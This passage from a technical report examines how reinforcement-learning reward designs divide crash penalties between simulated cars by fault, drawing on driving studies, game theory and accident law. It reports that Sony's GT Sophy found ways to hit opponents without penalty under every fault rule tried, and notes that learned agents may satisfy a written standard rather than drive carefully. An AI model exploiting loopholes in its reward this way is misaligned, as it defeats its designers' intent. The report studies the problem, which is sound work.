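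By contrast, the driver turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes in which it started in the wrong one, so a driver will sometimes follow a rule that the reward leaves out. But it did not do nearly as well with stop lines or waiting pedestrians.

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. For stop lines, they say they have not yet found a general algorithm for determining whether a car yielded. They had to judge their 63 test scenes by hand, which would not be feasible for the billions of steps in a training run. One difficulty, as the simplified rule above shows, is that when the other car waits, its recorded path no longer shows that it had to.

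Cole (2026), in *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, tries to make cars predictable instead of defining yielding. The reward includes a penalty when a car's movement differs from what a prediction model predicts, so that neighbours can tell whether the car intends to go or wait. Cole had not finished the training and benchmark tests when submitting the thesis. Even if the method prevents standoffs, a car that predictably takes someone else's right of way would avoid this penalty, unless the model has learned to predict lawful driving.

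Sisask and colleagues also suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues did. Human drivers mostly give way at the correct line, so a car that imitates them can learn the local convention without an algorithm that detects yielding. It may also learn their habit of rolling through stop signs.

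## Dividing the penalty in proportion to fault

Many crashes take two mistakes. If A pulls out without priority while B is speeding, a penalty on A alone teaches B nothing about its speed, and equal penalties ignore the difference between the two mistakes. A designer can instead divide the penalty. After a crash, car i receives

−k · sᵢ · H

where sᵢ is its fault share, H is the harm the crash did and k is the penalty coefficient. When Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues penalize every car in full, s is 1 for all of them. Under PHASE's rule, s is normally 1 for the car behind and 0 for the other.

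Several schemes lie between these two. The table applies them to a crash in which k · H is 2 points, A is 70% at fault and B 30%.

| Scheme | A loses | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay in full | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Full amount for the car more at fault, half for the other | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 for any contact, plus 1.5 times the fault share | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.50 |
| Fault share only | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
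| Only the car more at fault pays | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Switching from full penalties to fault shares also halves the total penalty. Unless a team doubled k, it couldn't tell whether the division by fault or the smaller total had changed the driving.

H should be the same number for both cars. Gigaflow's penalty grows with a car's own speed, so multiplying it by a fault share that already reflects speeding would count the speed twice. The speed at which the cars close on each other would be a better measure.

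The main advantage of a continuous share is that it has no cutoff. Under PHASE's rule, a few centimetres at contact can decide whether a car that cuts in gets the full penalty or none. If the share changed gradually with the cars' positions, those centimetres would make almost no difference. But someone has to set the share, and most designers who use unequal penalties have used fixed ones.

### Fixed amounts on a motorway ramp

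Capasso and colleagues charged a car without priority twice as much for a crash as a car with priority. Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the ratio ten to one and the amounts far larger. Their cars learn to join a motorway from a ramp by choosing only their acceleration, between −5 and 4 m/s². As printed, the reward is:

- +1,000 for merging without a collision;
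- −100,000 for an at-fault collision;
- −1,000,000 for a collision without fault;
- minus the size of the acceleration or braking at every step.

These figures penalise the car that is not at fault ten times as heavily as the car that is, and the paper gives no reason for this. The two penalties are almost certainly swapped. The dissertation behind the paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge* (Schester, 2023), gives −1,000,000 for an at-fault collision and −100,000 for one without fault. Schester explains the difference by noting that merging traffic must usually give way, so the car already on the motorway is typically not at fault.

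The dissertation uses this reward throughout, from the two-car system that preceded the 2024 paper to the larger scenes in that paper. *Automated Driving Highway Traffic Merging using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schester and Ortiz, 2021) had introduced the deep-learning approach. For the larger scenes, the dissertation and the 2024 paper both report their best networks after 350,000 and 4,325,000 training episodes, so they evidently describe the same runs. Only the original code could confirm which values the program used.

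Fault in this system depends on a car's place on the road. The merging car is at fault in any crash with motorway traffic, and the rear car is at fault in any crash with the car ahead in its lane. A motorway car that speeds up to close a gap still receives the lower penalty.

The ten-to-one ratio may have had little effect near the merge point. The discount factor is 0.9 per step of 0.1 seconds, so a reward loses half its value in about 0.7 seconds. Five seconds before the merge point, braking at the limit the whole way reduces the discounted reward by about 50 points. This is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a crash by about 1 percentage point for the merging car, or about 10 for the motorway car. One second before, these thresholds fall to about 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points, because either penalty then outweighs everything else in the reward.

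Schester's dissertation also contains a small board-game version of the merge, with penalties of 10,000 for the merging car and 1,000 for the motorway car. In one part of the game, each car can change speed to avoid a crash or carry on and risk one. Schester calculates a balance in which neither car would gain by changing how often it carries on. The merging car carries on 0.1% of the time and the motorway car 0.01%. The car with ten times the penalty takes the risk ten times as often because, in this kind of balance, each car's penalty determines how often *the other* takes the risk. Trained cars won't necessarily reach this balance, and one of them may always give way, as at the two-car crossing.

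### How the merging cars performed

Every car started at 70 mph, and the tests varied the ramp length and the merging car's starting position relative to the nearest motorway car. One set of tests had one merging car and two motorway cars. The "full scene" had two merging cars and at least two motorway cars. The table gives the collision rate from the worst starting position at each ramp length.

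| Ramp length | Best possible | Three cars | Full scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 60 to 90 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 m | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 40 m | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 10 to 30 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trained cars could beat the "best possible" figure at 40 metres because some of those ideal results assume the motorway car holds its speed, while the tests included traffic that sped up or slowed down. The full-scene collisions at 50 metres came from tests with gaps of 5 metres, exactly one car length. With 15-metre gaps and traffic at constant speed, the rear merging car crashed only from positions where the ideal driver would crash too.

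The failure at 100 metres came from a single starting position. The rear merging car slowed down early, then tried to accelerate past a motorway car just before the merge point.

The way Schester and Ortiz chose their network makes their results, which they call near-optimal, look better than they should. They saved the network every 25,000 episodes, ran the standard tests on each saved copy, kept the one with the fewest collisions and published its results from those same tests. Performance varied widely between copies. Total collisions in the full scene were 7,316 at 4.3 million episodes, 4,389 at 4.325 million and 12,017 at 4.4 million. Testing the chosen network on new scenes would have measured its performance more fairly.

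The full-scene table in the 2024 paper also leaves out the tests in which the motorway cars were themselves learners. According to the dissertation, the rear merging car had 552 collisions with learned traffic and 402 with traffic that mostly held its speed. Schester blames the network that drove the motorway cars. That network had the smaller collision penalty, but it also trained in only some of the episodes, so the comparison can't show whether the penalty was part of the problem.

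After about 7 million episodes, training collapsed. Every learned car, on the ramp and on the motorway, braked constantly at the full 5 m/s². Training continued to 10 million episodes without recovery. Constant braking did not prevent collisions. The network had also braked constantly after its first 25,000 episodes, when the tests recorded 11,709 collisions. A good merge sometimes requires acceleration, for example when the merging car is slightly ahead.

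Schester and Ortiz describe the collapse as a local minimum, a poor solution that small changes don't improve, and suggest tuning the network further. This is plausible because the network's last step maps the output into the permitted range with a curve that is almost flat at both ends, so once the output reaches full braking, training can barely change it. Penalties of up to a million points may have helped push it there, but Schester and Ortiz report no run with smaller ones.

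### Gran Turismo Sophy: a charge for contact and more for fault

Fixed penalties require a verdict on every crash. Sony AI found these verdicts hard to automate when it built GT Sophy, a learned driver for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how the driver had to respect sportsmanship rules that nobody has fully written down. Light contact is often acceptable in a race. Human stewards decide when it isn't and penalize the driver they hold responsible.

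Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* explains that the team at first penalized GT Sophy for any collision it was involved in. The team also tried several fault rules that approximated the stewards' judgement, but GT Sophy found a way to hit opponents without a penalty under every one. The problem showed up in a test race a week before a July 2021 event against some of the world's best human players.

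In that last week, the team moved to a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for the worst kinds. Sony AI lists three terms:

- an any-collision penalty, which applies whoever caused the contact;
- a rear-end penalty;
- an unsporting-collision penalty, used only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track of the Le Mans 24-hour race.

The unsporting-collision penalty applies when GT Sophy runs into the back or side of an opponent on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a bend unless an opponent hit GT Sophy from behind. Wurman and colleagues added it because raising the any-collision penalty on that track had made the driver timid. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a short account of the work, also describes drivers becoming timid if the penalty is too high and dangerous if it is too low.

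The any-collision penalty limits how much a driver can gain from a loophole in the fault rule. Suppose that nudging an opponent wide gains a place worth 0.3 points, and that the penalty is 2 points if the fault rule detects the nudge and nothing if it doesn't. A driver that has found a loophole gains 0.3 points every time. If 0.5 of those 2 points applies to any contact, the same manoeuvre loses 0.2 points even when the fault rule fails to detect it. However, a blameless driver also loses 0.5 points whenever someone hits it.

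GT Sophy was faster than the human drivers but still lost the July event, partly because of penalties from the stewards. It won the rematch in October. By then the team had also enlarged the agent's network and changed the opponents it trained against, so the win can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Ordinary traffic is in some ways easier than racing, since hardly any contact is acceptable. But a fault rule for city driving has to cover many more situations than one for a race track, so it probably has loopholes too.

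### Computing a share from the risk each driver added

A designer who wants continuous shares could borrow standard percentages from accident law or compute the shares for each crash. They could be computed with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. The method adds the participants one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order.

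Suppose driver 1 was speeding and driver 2 pulled out into too small a gap. The simulator reruns the scene many times, with a careful driver in place of one or both of them, and measures how much each combination raises the risk of a crash. These numbers are invented:

| Who made a mistake | Added crash risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Driver 1 only | 0.04 |
| Driver 2 only | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.19 |

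If driver 1's mistake is counted first, it adds 0.04 to the risk. If it is counted second, it raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.19, adding 0.17. The average is 0.105. For driver 2, the two figures are 0.02 and 0.15, which average 0.085. The two averages add up to the full risk of 0.19, so driver 1's share is about 55% and driver 2's about 45%.

With two drivers, the method penalizes each one for the risk they would have created alone, plus half of the risk that arises only from the combination of their mistakes. Here, the combination accounts for 0.13 of the 0.19, so the shares are nearly equal even though driver 1's mistake was twice as dangerous by itself as driver 2's.

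The shares depend on using risks in the table. If the simulator only checked whether this particular crash would still have happened, each entry would be 0 or 1. The penalty would then always split 50–50 if the crash needed both mistakes, however slight one of them was, or if either mistake alone would have caused it.

Measuring risks takes a lot of computation. Estimating a risk near 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 800 reruns, so measuring four combinations for one crash takes about 3,200 reruns, or 320,000 simulated steps for a ten-second scene. With ten drivers there would be 1,024 combinations. Early in training, when cars crash constantly, a designer would have to use a rough estimate or a second network that predicts the shares.

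The designer also has to choose how the careful driver behaves. A car doing 55 km/h has made a mistake if the careful driver does 50, but not if the careful driver does 60. When no car has made a mistake by this standard, there is no added risk to divide, and the designer needs another rule for the crash.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Q-value*, used a network to estimate each agent's Shapley value, a measure of how much it contributed to a reward that the whole group shared. One of their tests was a junction game in which simple simulated cars on fixed routes learned when to move and when to brake. These values measure a car's contribution to the group's score, which is not the same as fault. A car that drives correctly can still lower the score if it is in the wrong place when another car makes a mistake.

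### Blame when avoiding the crash was costly

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value in a definition that also takes account of what people knew and what it would have cost them to act differently. For a person or a group, the blame for an outcome, compared with one alternative, is

(r − r′) · (N − c) / N

where r is the probability of the outcome given what they did, r′ is its probability under the alternative, c is the extra cost of the alternative and N is a constant larger than any cost. The alternative that gives the highest figure determines the blame. A large N means that cost is a poor excuse.

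In the earlier example, driver 1 could have lowered the risk by 0.17, driver 2 by 0.15 and the pair by 0.19. If the alternatives cost nothing, dividing the pair's blame with the Shapley value again gives driver 1 55% and driver 2 45%. If instead waiting costs driver 2 two units, slowing down costs driver 1 nothing and N is 10, driver 2's blame falls to 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12. The pair's best alternative is then for driver 1 alone to slow down, which makes the pair's blame 0.17. The shares become about 65% and 35%.

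The probabilities in this definition come from what a person believed at the time. A driver who had no reason to expect a car behind a parked lorry therefore gets little blame for hitting that car. A policy network has no explicit beliefs, so a designer would have to write down what a driver in its position should have expected. The designer could then leave out dangers that no driver could have seen from that position.

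Friedenberg and Halpern's paper is theoretical. They trained no drivers with their definition and didn't use it to measure recorded traffic.

### Taking away another driver's options

The measure proposed by George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) needs fewer reruns and can also be applied without a crash. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions*, they count how many safe actions one agent leaves to another. In simplified form, i's responsibility towards j is

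(n₀ − n) / n₀

where n is the number of actions j could take without a collision, given what i did, and n₀ is the number j would have had if i had made the move expected of it.

Suppose a car can choose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. Eight are safe if its neighbour stays in lane, but only two are safe if the neighbour cuts in. The neighbour's responsibility is (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. If the neighbour had slowed down and made all nine safe, its responsibility would have been negative, which indicates a courteous move.

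This measure could fill a gap in a right-of-way reward, because it fully counts the cut-in even if the other car brakes and nobody crashes. But someone has to specify the expected move, because any car on the road takes some space from the others, and only a norm determines whether it was entitled to that space.

Counting actions is also crude because it treats losing one of nine options, which hardly matters, the same as losing the last one, which makes a crash certain. The scores don't always add up to 1, either. If A scores 0.75 towards B and B scores 0.25 towards A, a designer could give them 75% and 25% of the penalty. But if both score 0.1, scaling the scores to add up to 1 would divide the whole penalty equally between two cars that had barely affected each other.

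George and colleagues applied their measure to agents moving around a grid. They used it to analyse the agents' behaviour, not to train any agents.

### Learning the shares from recorded drivers

In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learn the shares of responsibility from human driving instead of defining them. They start from a control barrier function, which is a formula for how safe a situation is, together with a limit on how fast that safety may fall. When two cars approach each other, the actions of both affect whether they stay within the limit, so the effort of staying within it can be divided between them.

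For example, if the cars must reduce their closing speed by 4 m/s every second, one could contribute 3 m/s and the other 1 m/s. Cosner and colleagues trained a model on recorded traffic to predict how drivers divide this effort in different scenes. They used its predictions to control a simulated car, which could rely on other cars to do their usual share instead of planning for the worst case. They also used the model to analyse unsafe driving after it had happened.

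Among the methods for computing responsibility in traffic, this one has come closest to being used to drive a car. But the shares of responsibility limited a controller's actions and were not used as a penalty to teach a car from its crashes. To use them in the formula at the start of the section, a designer could compare each car's contribution before a crash with the contribution the model predicted, then divide the penalty in proportion to how far each car fell short.

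A learned share describes what drivers usually do, which may differ from what they should do. If drivers on a main road regularly brake for others who push in from a side road, the model will assign much of the effort to the main-road driver. A penalty based on that share would punish the main-road driver for failing to make room for someone who should have waited.

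## How each way of charging changes the drivers' caution

Economists have studied how to divide the cost of real accidents since at least the 1970s, and their theory can predict what each way of charging would teach two simulated drivers. Brown (1973) gave a formal economic model of accidents in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. In this kind of model, people lose something by taking care, such as time when they slow down, and the best outcome has the lowest sum of these losses and expected harm.

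The best level of care is often not the one with the fewest crashes. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident does harm of 100. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, which reduces expected harm by 5. High care costs another 3 but lowers the chance only to 8%, which reduces expected harm by another 2, so moderate care is best. Shavell adds that very severe punishment might be the right rule if the only goal were to minimize accidents, but probably not once the benefits of driving are counted too.

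### Two drivers, four ways to charge

Suppose two drivers choose levels of care x₁ and x₂, which cost them that many points. The chance of a crash is

1 / ((1 + x₁)(1 + x₂))

and a crash does 8 points of harm in total. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If neither driver takes any care, a crash is certain. The total cost is lowest when both take care of 1, which costs 2 points in care and leaves a 25% chance of losing 8, or 2 points on average.

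Each driver minimizes the sum of its care and its expected penalty. If driver 1's penalty for a crash is H₁, its best level of care satisfies (1 + x₁)²(1 + x₂) = H₁. The table lists the outcomes in which neither driver would gain by changing only its own care. Total cost counts the harm of a crash once, as 8, whatever the penalties are.

| Who pays after a crash | Care of driver 1 | Care of driver 2 | Chance of a crash | Total cost |
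|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 4.00 |
| Both pay 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 40% | 4.35 |
| Driver 1 always pays 8 | 1.83 | 0 | 35% | 4.66 |
| Driver 1 pays 8 if its care was below 1, otherwise driver 2 pays 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 4.00 |

Splitting the collision penalty equally makes both drivers too careless, because each bears the full burden of its own care but gets only half the benefit. If driver 1 always bears the whole penalty, it is very careful and driver 2 takes no care. This prevents more crashes than the equal split, but the combined burden of care and crashes is greater, because driver 1's last units of care prevent fewer crashes than driver 2's first units would have.

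Driver 1 also has to know that it will be the one penalised. If neither driver can predict which of them that will be, each expects an average penalty of 4 and drives as it would under an equal split. A snapshot rule whose result depends on a few centimetres at contact could have this effect.

The last row is a simple version of negligence, the legal rule that makes a driver liable for failing to take due care. Driver 1 can avoid the penalty by choosing a care level of 1. If it chooses less, its care and expected penalty add up to more than 3 points. When Driver 1 chooses 1, Driver 2 faces the full penalty of 8 points for any crash that still happens, so it also chooses 1.

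This rule still works reasonably well if the designer sets the standard of due care somewhat wrong. If the standard is 0.5 instead of 1, driver 1 chooses a care level of 0.5, driver 2 partly compensates with a care level of 1.31, and the total cost is 4.12. If the standard is 2, the total cost is 4.27. Both totals are lower than under an equal split.

The tolerance comes from charging driver 2 for crashes that happen despite driver 1's due care. If the designer instead holds both drivers to the same standard and charges nobody when both meet it, they still take the right care at a standard of 1. But at a standard of 0.5, both take only 0.5 care, the chance of a crash is 44% and the total cost is 4.56. A careful victim of a real accident is still injured, but a simulated car loses nothing unless someone writes the loss into its reward.

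A fault share that changes with the drivers' care can also do better than a fixed split. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, give driver 1 the share

(σ₁/x₁) / (σ₁/x₁ + σ₂/x₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ (sigma) are the standards of care for the two drivers. With equal standards, driver 1's share is x₂/(x₁ + x₂). Two equally careful drivers still pay 4 each, but being more careful now lowers a driver's share as well as the chance of a crash. In the two-driver model, this is enough to bring both to care of 1. The exact match is a coincidence of choosing a harm of 8. If the harm were 64, the best care would be 3, and this rule would produce about 2.8, compared with 2.2 under a fixed equal split.

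### Penalties don't have to add up to the harm

When one driver pays damages to another, their combined losses still equal the harm. A court can shift an 8-point loss from one driver to the other or divide it, but it can't use damages for that loss to make each of them bear 8. A simulator can charge both drivers the full loss, and doing so gives the best result in the table without a fault rule, a standard of care or any record of what happened before the crash.

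The difference matters more when drivers also choose how much to drive. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that drivers who must pay only if they are negligent take due care but drive too much, because they pay nothing for accidents that happen despite that care. Both parties would choose the right amount of activity only if each bore the whole loss. The paper proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can produce both the right care and the right amount of activity.

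The simulator usually decides how many trips a car makes, but the car still chooses how often to change lanes or take a gap in traffic. Under the negligence rule in the table, driver 1 loses only 1 point per manoeuvre, for taking care, so it would make a manoeuvre worth 1.5 points even though the expected harm is another 2 points. If both drivers are charged for the full harm, each takes it into account.

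Real law could come closer to this with payments to the state. Di and colleagues describe a later proposal by Shavell, for roads with only automated vehicles, as effectively a tax on accidents.

### The case against charging both

Charging both drivers in full penalizes some that did nothing wrong, which adds noise to training. Suppose another car hits a driver in 2% of episodes whatever the driver does, and the driver loses 0.75 points each time. The penalty lowers the return from every action equally, so the best action stays the same but becomes harder to find. Even if this were the only noise, the algorithm would need roughly 900 episodes of each of two actions to detect a difference of 0.01 points between them. Large simulators can run that many, but the same noise affects thousands of other choices that the network is learning at the same time.

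Penalties for unavoidable crashes can also discourage cars from driving at all. A car can't reduce its risk of being rear-ended by steering better, but it may be able to by never entering the road. This is part of why agents that are heavily penalized early in training learn to stand still.

Even a skilled driver may become too timid if it learns among careless ones. In the two-driver model, a driver with a collision penalty of 8 raises its care from 1 to 1.83 when the other takes none. That much care is right around a reckless driver but excessive around normal ones. GT Sophy's developers saw similar timidity on one track when they raised the penalty for any contact. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* that over-cautious automated cars confuse human drivers, hold up traffic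 and cause accidents, though their experiments don't measure these effects.

Charging the blameless driver less, as a compromise, gives up most of the benefit in this model. If the penalty is 8 for driver 1 and 4 for driver 2, their care is 1.52 and 0.26, the chance of a crash is 31% and the total cost is 4.30, only slightly below the 4.35 under an equal split. The model leaves out noise and the difficulty of learning, so it can't show that penalizing only the car at fault was a mistake in PHASE.

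### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the care model, more care from either driver always helps, but at a crossing one car should wait while the other goes, and if both wait they waste time. In the example with cars A and B from the start of the report, a car that went while the other waited earned 0.55 points, a car that waited earned 0.45 and each car in a crash earned 0.05.

If two identical drivers have no way to tell who should go, each might choose at random whether to drive on or wait. They are in equilibrium when each drives on 20% of the time, because both choices then give the same average return. At that rate, they crash in 4% of meetings and both wait in 64%.

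| Penalty for a crash | Each car drives on | Both crash | Both wait | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 20% | 4% | 64% | 0.45 |
| 1.50 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 0.45 |
| 7.50 | 2% | 0.04% | 96% | 0.45 |

A heavier penalty prevents crashes, but almost all the crashes it prevents become standoffs instead. The average return doesn't improve, because a car could earn the same 0.45 by always waiting.

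Right of way avoids both crashes and standoffs by giving both cars the same signal about who goes first. If B has priority and both know it, B earns 0.55 and A earns 0.45. Neither gains by disobeying, since A would crash and B would lose time. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Any signal that both cars can see would work, even a coin toss, as long as the cars have learned the same response to it, but legal priority is useful because human drivers know it too.

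Fault-based penalties can also determine which car goes first, if they are unequal enough. Suppose only car A, which lacks priority, is penalized for a crash, and cars may drive on afterwards. Car B then scores 0.55 by going, whatever A does, so B always goes and A has to wait. This works only if B's penalty is below about 0.15 points. Halving it from 0.75 to 0.375 still leaves two stable outcomes, one where A goes first and one where B does.

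By the same reasoning, Capasso and colleagues' two-to-one penalties would probably not have determined which car went first without the colours that showed each car which had priority.

Charging B nothing gives it no reason to brake when A pulls out by mistake. Showing both cars which one has priority and charging both in full gives them an order to follow and a reason to avoid a crash when one gets it wrong. But they still have to learn to use the signal, and the Tartu drivers showed no sign of learning to use stop lines.

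### Rewards that include the other driver

In Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, two cars meet on a residential street where parked cars leave room for only one to pass. Neither has priority, so one has to pull into a gap. When the cars are within 80 metres of each other, each receives a reward at every step proportional to

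(1 − c) · own speed + c · other car's speed

where c, its cooperativeness, is between 0 and 0.5. A car with c = 0 cares only about its own progress, and one with c = 0.5 doesn't mind which of them moves. Each car knows its own c but can't see the other's.

This reward includes the other car's progress but not its crash penalty. In a crash, each car loses 3 points, or its own speed in metres per second if that is higher. A car also loses 3 points if it runs out of time, so a slow crash is no worse for it than an unresolved standoff.

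Cars trained with Killing and colleagues' method got through in 99.1% of test runs on average, compared with 89.1% and 96.4% for two hand-written programs. The programs failed mostly when both cars had the same options available, which is where chicken is hardest. The learned drivers could break the tie, and the researchers suspect that they did it by watching small details of each other's movements. They did about as well with partners from other training runs, so they had not simply learned a private convention with copies of themselves. (The partners had the same reward and training method, though, and a human driver might move differently.)

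More cooperative cars took longer to get through. The best trained driver was most reliable at a moderate c of 0.3, where it succeeded 99.5% of the time no matter how cooperative the other car was. Killing and colleagues could not tell which driver was responsible for a failed run.

Counting the other driver's return at full weight would not determine who goes first. If each car at the crossing received the average of both returns, A would do equally well whether it or B went first, but they would still have to avoid both going or both waiting. If they chose at random, each would drive on 10% of the time instead of 20%.

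Such a reward does work well in the care model. Valiente and colleagues give each automated car

r · cos φ + r′ · sin φ

where r is its own reward and r′ combines the rewards of nearby vehicles, including their crashes. The angle φ (phi) runs from 0° for a selfish car to 90° for one that cares only about others. If both drivers in the care model pay 4 and φ is 45°, each gives the other's penalty as much weight as its own. Their care rises from 0.59 to 1, just as if both had paid 8. At 30° it is 0.85.

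Valiente and colleagues tested this in scenes where a car had to join or leave a motorway. Up to four of the cars were learning, and the rest followed fixed driving formulas. Counting others' rewards helped more as the surrounding drivers became more aggressive. A separate program also blocked actions that would soon lead to a crash, so the reward was not the only thing preventing crashes.

### Collisions by penalty coefficient in Tartu

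Sisask and colleagues recorded which drivers crashed during the last tenth of training. In 49% of collisions, at least one car had a collision coefficient below 0.1, the lowest tenth of the range, and in 8% both did. The other figures in this table follow from the coefficients being drawn uniformly at random, assuming the 49% includes the 8%.

| Coefficients | Share of all pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate compared with the last row |
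|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | about 13 times |
| One below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 3.6 times |
| Neither below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 1 |

In the care model, each driver's care divides the chance of a crash by its own factor. If one nearly unpenalized driver makes a crash 3.6 times as likely even when the other is careful, two such drivers should make it about 13 times as likely (3.6 × 3.6), which is roughly what happened.

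Some of the difference may arise because only cars with a coefficient below 0.5 keep driving after a crash, so only they can crash again. That would raise the collision count for careless cars even if they drove no worse before their first crash.

The model is less accurate above the lowest coefficients. Under its formula, quadrupling a driver's penalty should halve the chance of a crash if neither car knows the other's coefficient. But Sisask and colleagues found that when one car had a low coefficient, the other's value made little difference. They suggest that one driver's ability to avoid a collision is limited. Raising the penalty for leaving the road also had little effect once the coefficient was above 0.25, as cars with higher values hit the road edge about equally often.

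If the effect of collision penalties levels off in the same way, it may matter less than the care model implies whether both cars are charged in full or split the charge. Lowering a car's coefficient from 1 to 0.5 might hardly change its driving, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 might change it a lot.

### When one driver relies on the other's care

In the care model, each driver takes less care when the other takes more. For example, if both drivers face a collision penalty of 8 and driver 2's care is fixed at 3, driver 1 lowers its own from 1 to 0.41.

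Di and colleagues studied this effect between people and automated cars. In their model, a manufacturer chooses how careful its cars are by buying better or worse sensors, and human drivers then decide how carefully to drive around them. A lawmaker can adjust the standards of care, but the results described here are for equal standards.

As the automated share of traffic rose to about 70%, the manufacturer made its cars more careful, and human drivers became less careful around them. Beyond that point, sensor costs outweighed the savings from fewer crashes, so the manufacturer made its cars slightly less careful, and human drivers became more careful. Human drivers were always less careful around automated cars than around each other, an effect economists call moral hazard.

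These results come from formulas, not observations of drivers, and the researchers chose the formulas partly to guarantee a single stable outcome. They also tuned the model to a stated human crash rate of 0.08 per encounter, but the figures they cite, 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, work out to 0.008.

The model requires people to recognize automated cars. Simulated cars could similarly take advantage of a careful neighbour if they could identify it. In Tartu, they could have judged a neighbour's caution only from how it moved.

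Di and colleagues assume that one manufacturer makes all the automated cars. When two of them collide, the manufacturer bears the whole loss, so dividing the blame between them changes nothing. In self-play, one network drives every car, but the usual training method adjusts each car's actions according to that car's own return. Two cars that split a penalty can therefore still take too little care.

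### Where learned drivers depart from the theory

Shavell's rational drivers know in advance how their care affects the risk and choose the level that serves them best. A learning car has to discover that relationship by crashing. Suppose it crashes once in 10,000 episodes and a small change of habit would halve that rate. Telling the two habits apart with reasonable confidence from crashes alone would take about 240,000 episodes with each. As driving improves and crashes become rarer, the car therefore learns more slowly from the penalty, and its caution may stop increasing well before it reaches the level that the theory predicts.

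Discounting also lowers caution, because a car loses time as soon as it slows down, while a crash may be several seconds away. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty of 8 points four seconds ahead counts as about 5.4. If both drivers in the care model face that smaller penalty, their care falls from 1 to 0.75 and the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 33%. To restore the original level of care, a designer would have to raise the penalty by about half.

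The theory also compares drivers after they have adjusted to each other, but they may never fully adjust to each other in training. Schester and Ortiz's merging cars, for example, ended up braking constantly.

Another problem with negligence rules is that the designer has to measure care. Shavell's 1980 analysis treats care as a single number and assumes that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care. On a simulated road, care includes speed, distance, position and timing, and if meeting the written standard is easier than driving carefully, a car will tend to learn to meet the standard instead. Charging both cars in full avoids this problem, because a car can't reduce its penalty by changing how the crash looks to a fault rule.

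## How traffic law assigns fault, and where simulated penalties differ

Some legal systems make one driver bear the whole loss from a crash, some divide it by percentage, and some hold a car's owner liable even when nobody drove badly. Lawmakers also separate rules of conduct, such as giving way or keeping to the speed limit, from rules of liability, which determine who pays after an accident, whereas a reward function tends to merge the two.

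### Who pays when both drivers made a mistake

In the United States, whether an injured person who was partly at fault can recover compensation, and how much, depends on the state. Under contributory negligence, a person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply this rule, with some exceptions. Most other states use comparative negligence, which reduces the compensation by the injured person's share of the fault. California and New York use the pure form, in which a driver who was 90% at fault can still claim 10% of the loss. Under the modified form, a driver whose share reaches a threshold of about half can't claim anything.

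Suppose driver A is 30% at fault, driver B is 70% at fault, and each suffers a loss of $10,000.

| Rule | A ends up bearing | B ends up bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence | $3,000 | $17,000 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $6,000 | $14,000 |

Only pure comparative negligence makes each driver's share of the combined loss equal their share of the fault. A designer who wants to copy comparative negligence therefore has to choose a version.

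In China, traffic police issue a written finding that assigns each party full, primary, equal, secondary or no responsibility. Courts and insurers then turn that grade into a percentage, often about 70% for primary responsibility, though practice varies between provinces.

Insurers in Ontario use a fixed list. The Government of Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) describe common crashes, most of them with a diagram, and set each driver's percentage. Law Times' *Fault determination rules* explains that insurers use these standard diagrams to settle who pays and how much. Nova Scotia has a similar list in the Province of Nova Scotia's *Automobile Insurance Fault Determination Regulations* (2012). These are some of Ontario's percentages:

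| Crash | Fault |
|---|---|
| A car hits the rear of a car ahead in the same lane | Rear car 100% |
| A car changes lanes and hits a car in the next lane | Car changing lanes 100% |
| A car turns left into the path of oncoming traffic | Turning car 100% |
| A car turns left at an intersection while another is overtaking it | Turning car 25%, overtaking car 75% |
| The same crash at a driveway | 50% each |
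| Two cars collide at traffic lights and nobody can establish whether either ran a red light | 50% each |

Fault percentages don't always add up to 100. When three moving cars collide in one lane, the middle driver is 50% at fault for hitting the first car, whose driver is not at fault. The last driver is 100% at fault for hitting the middle car.

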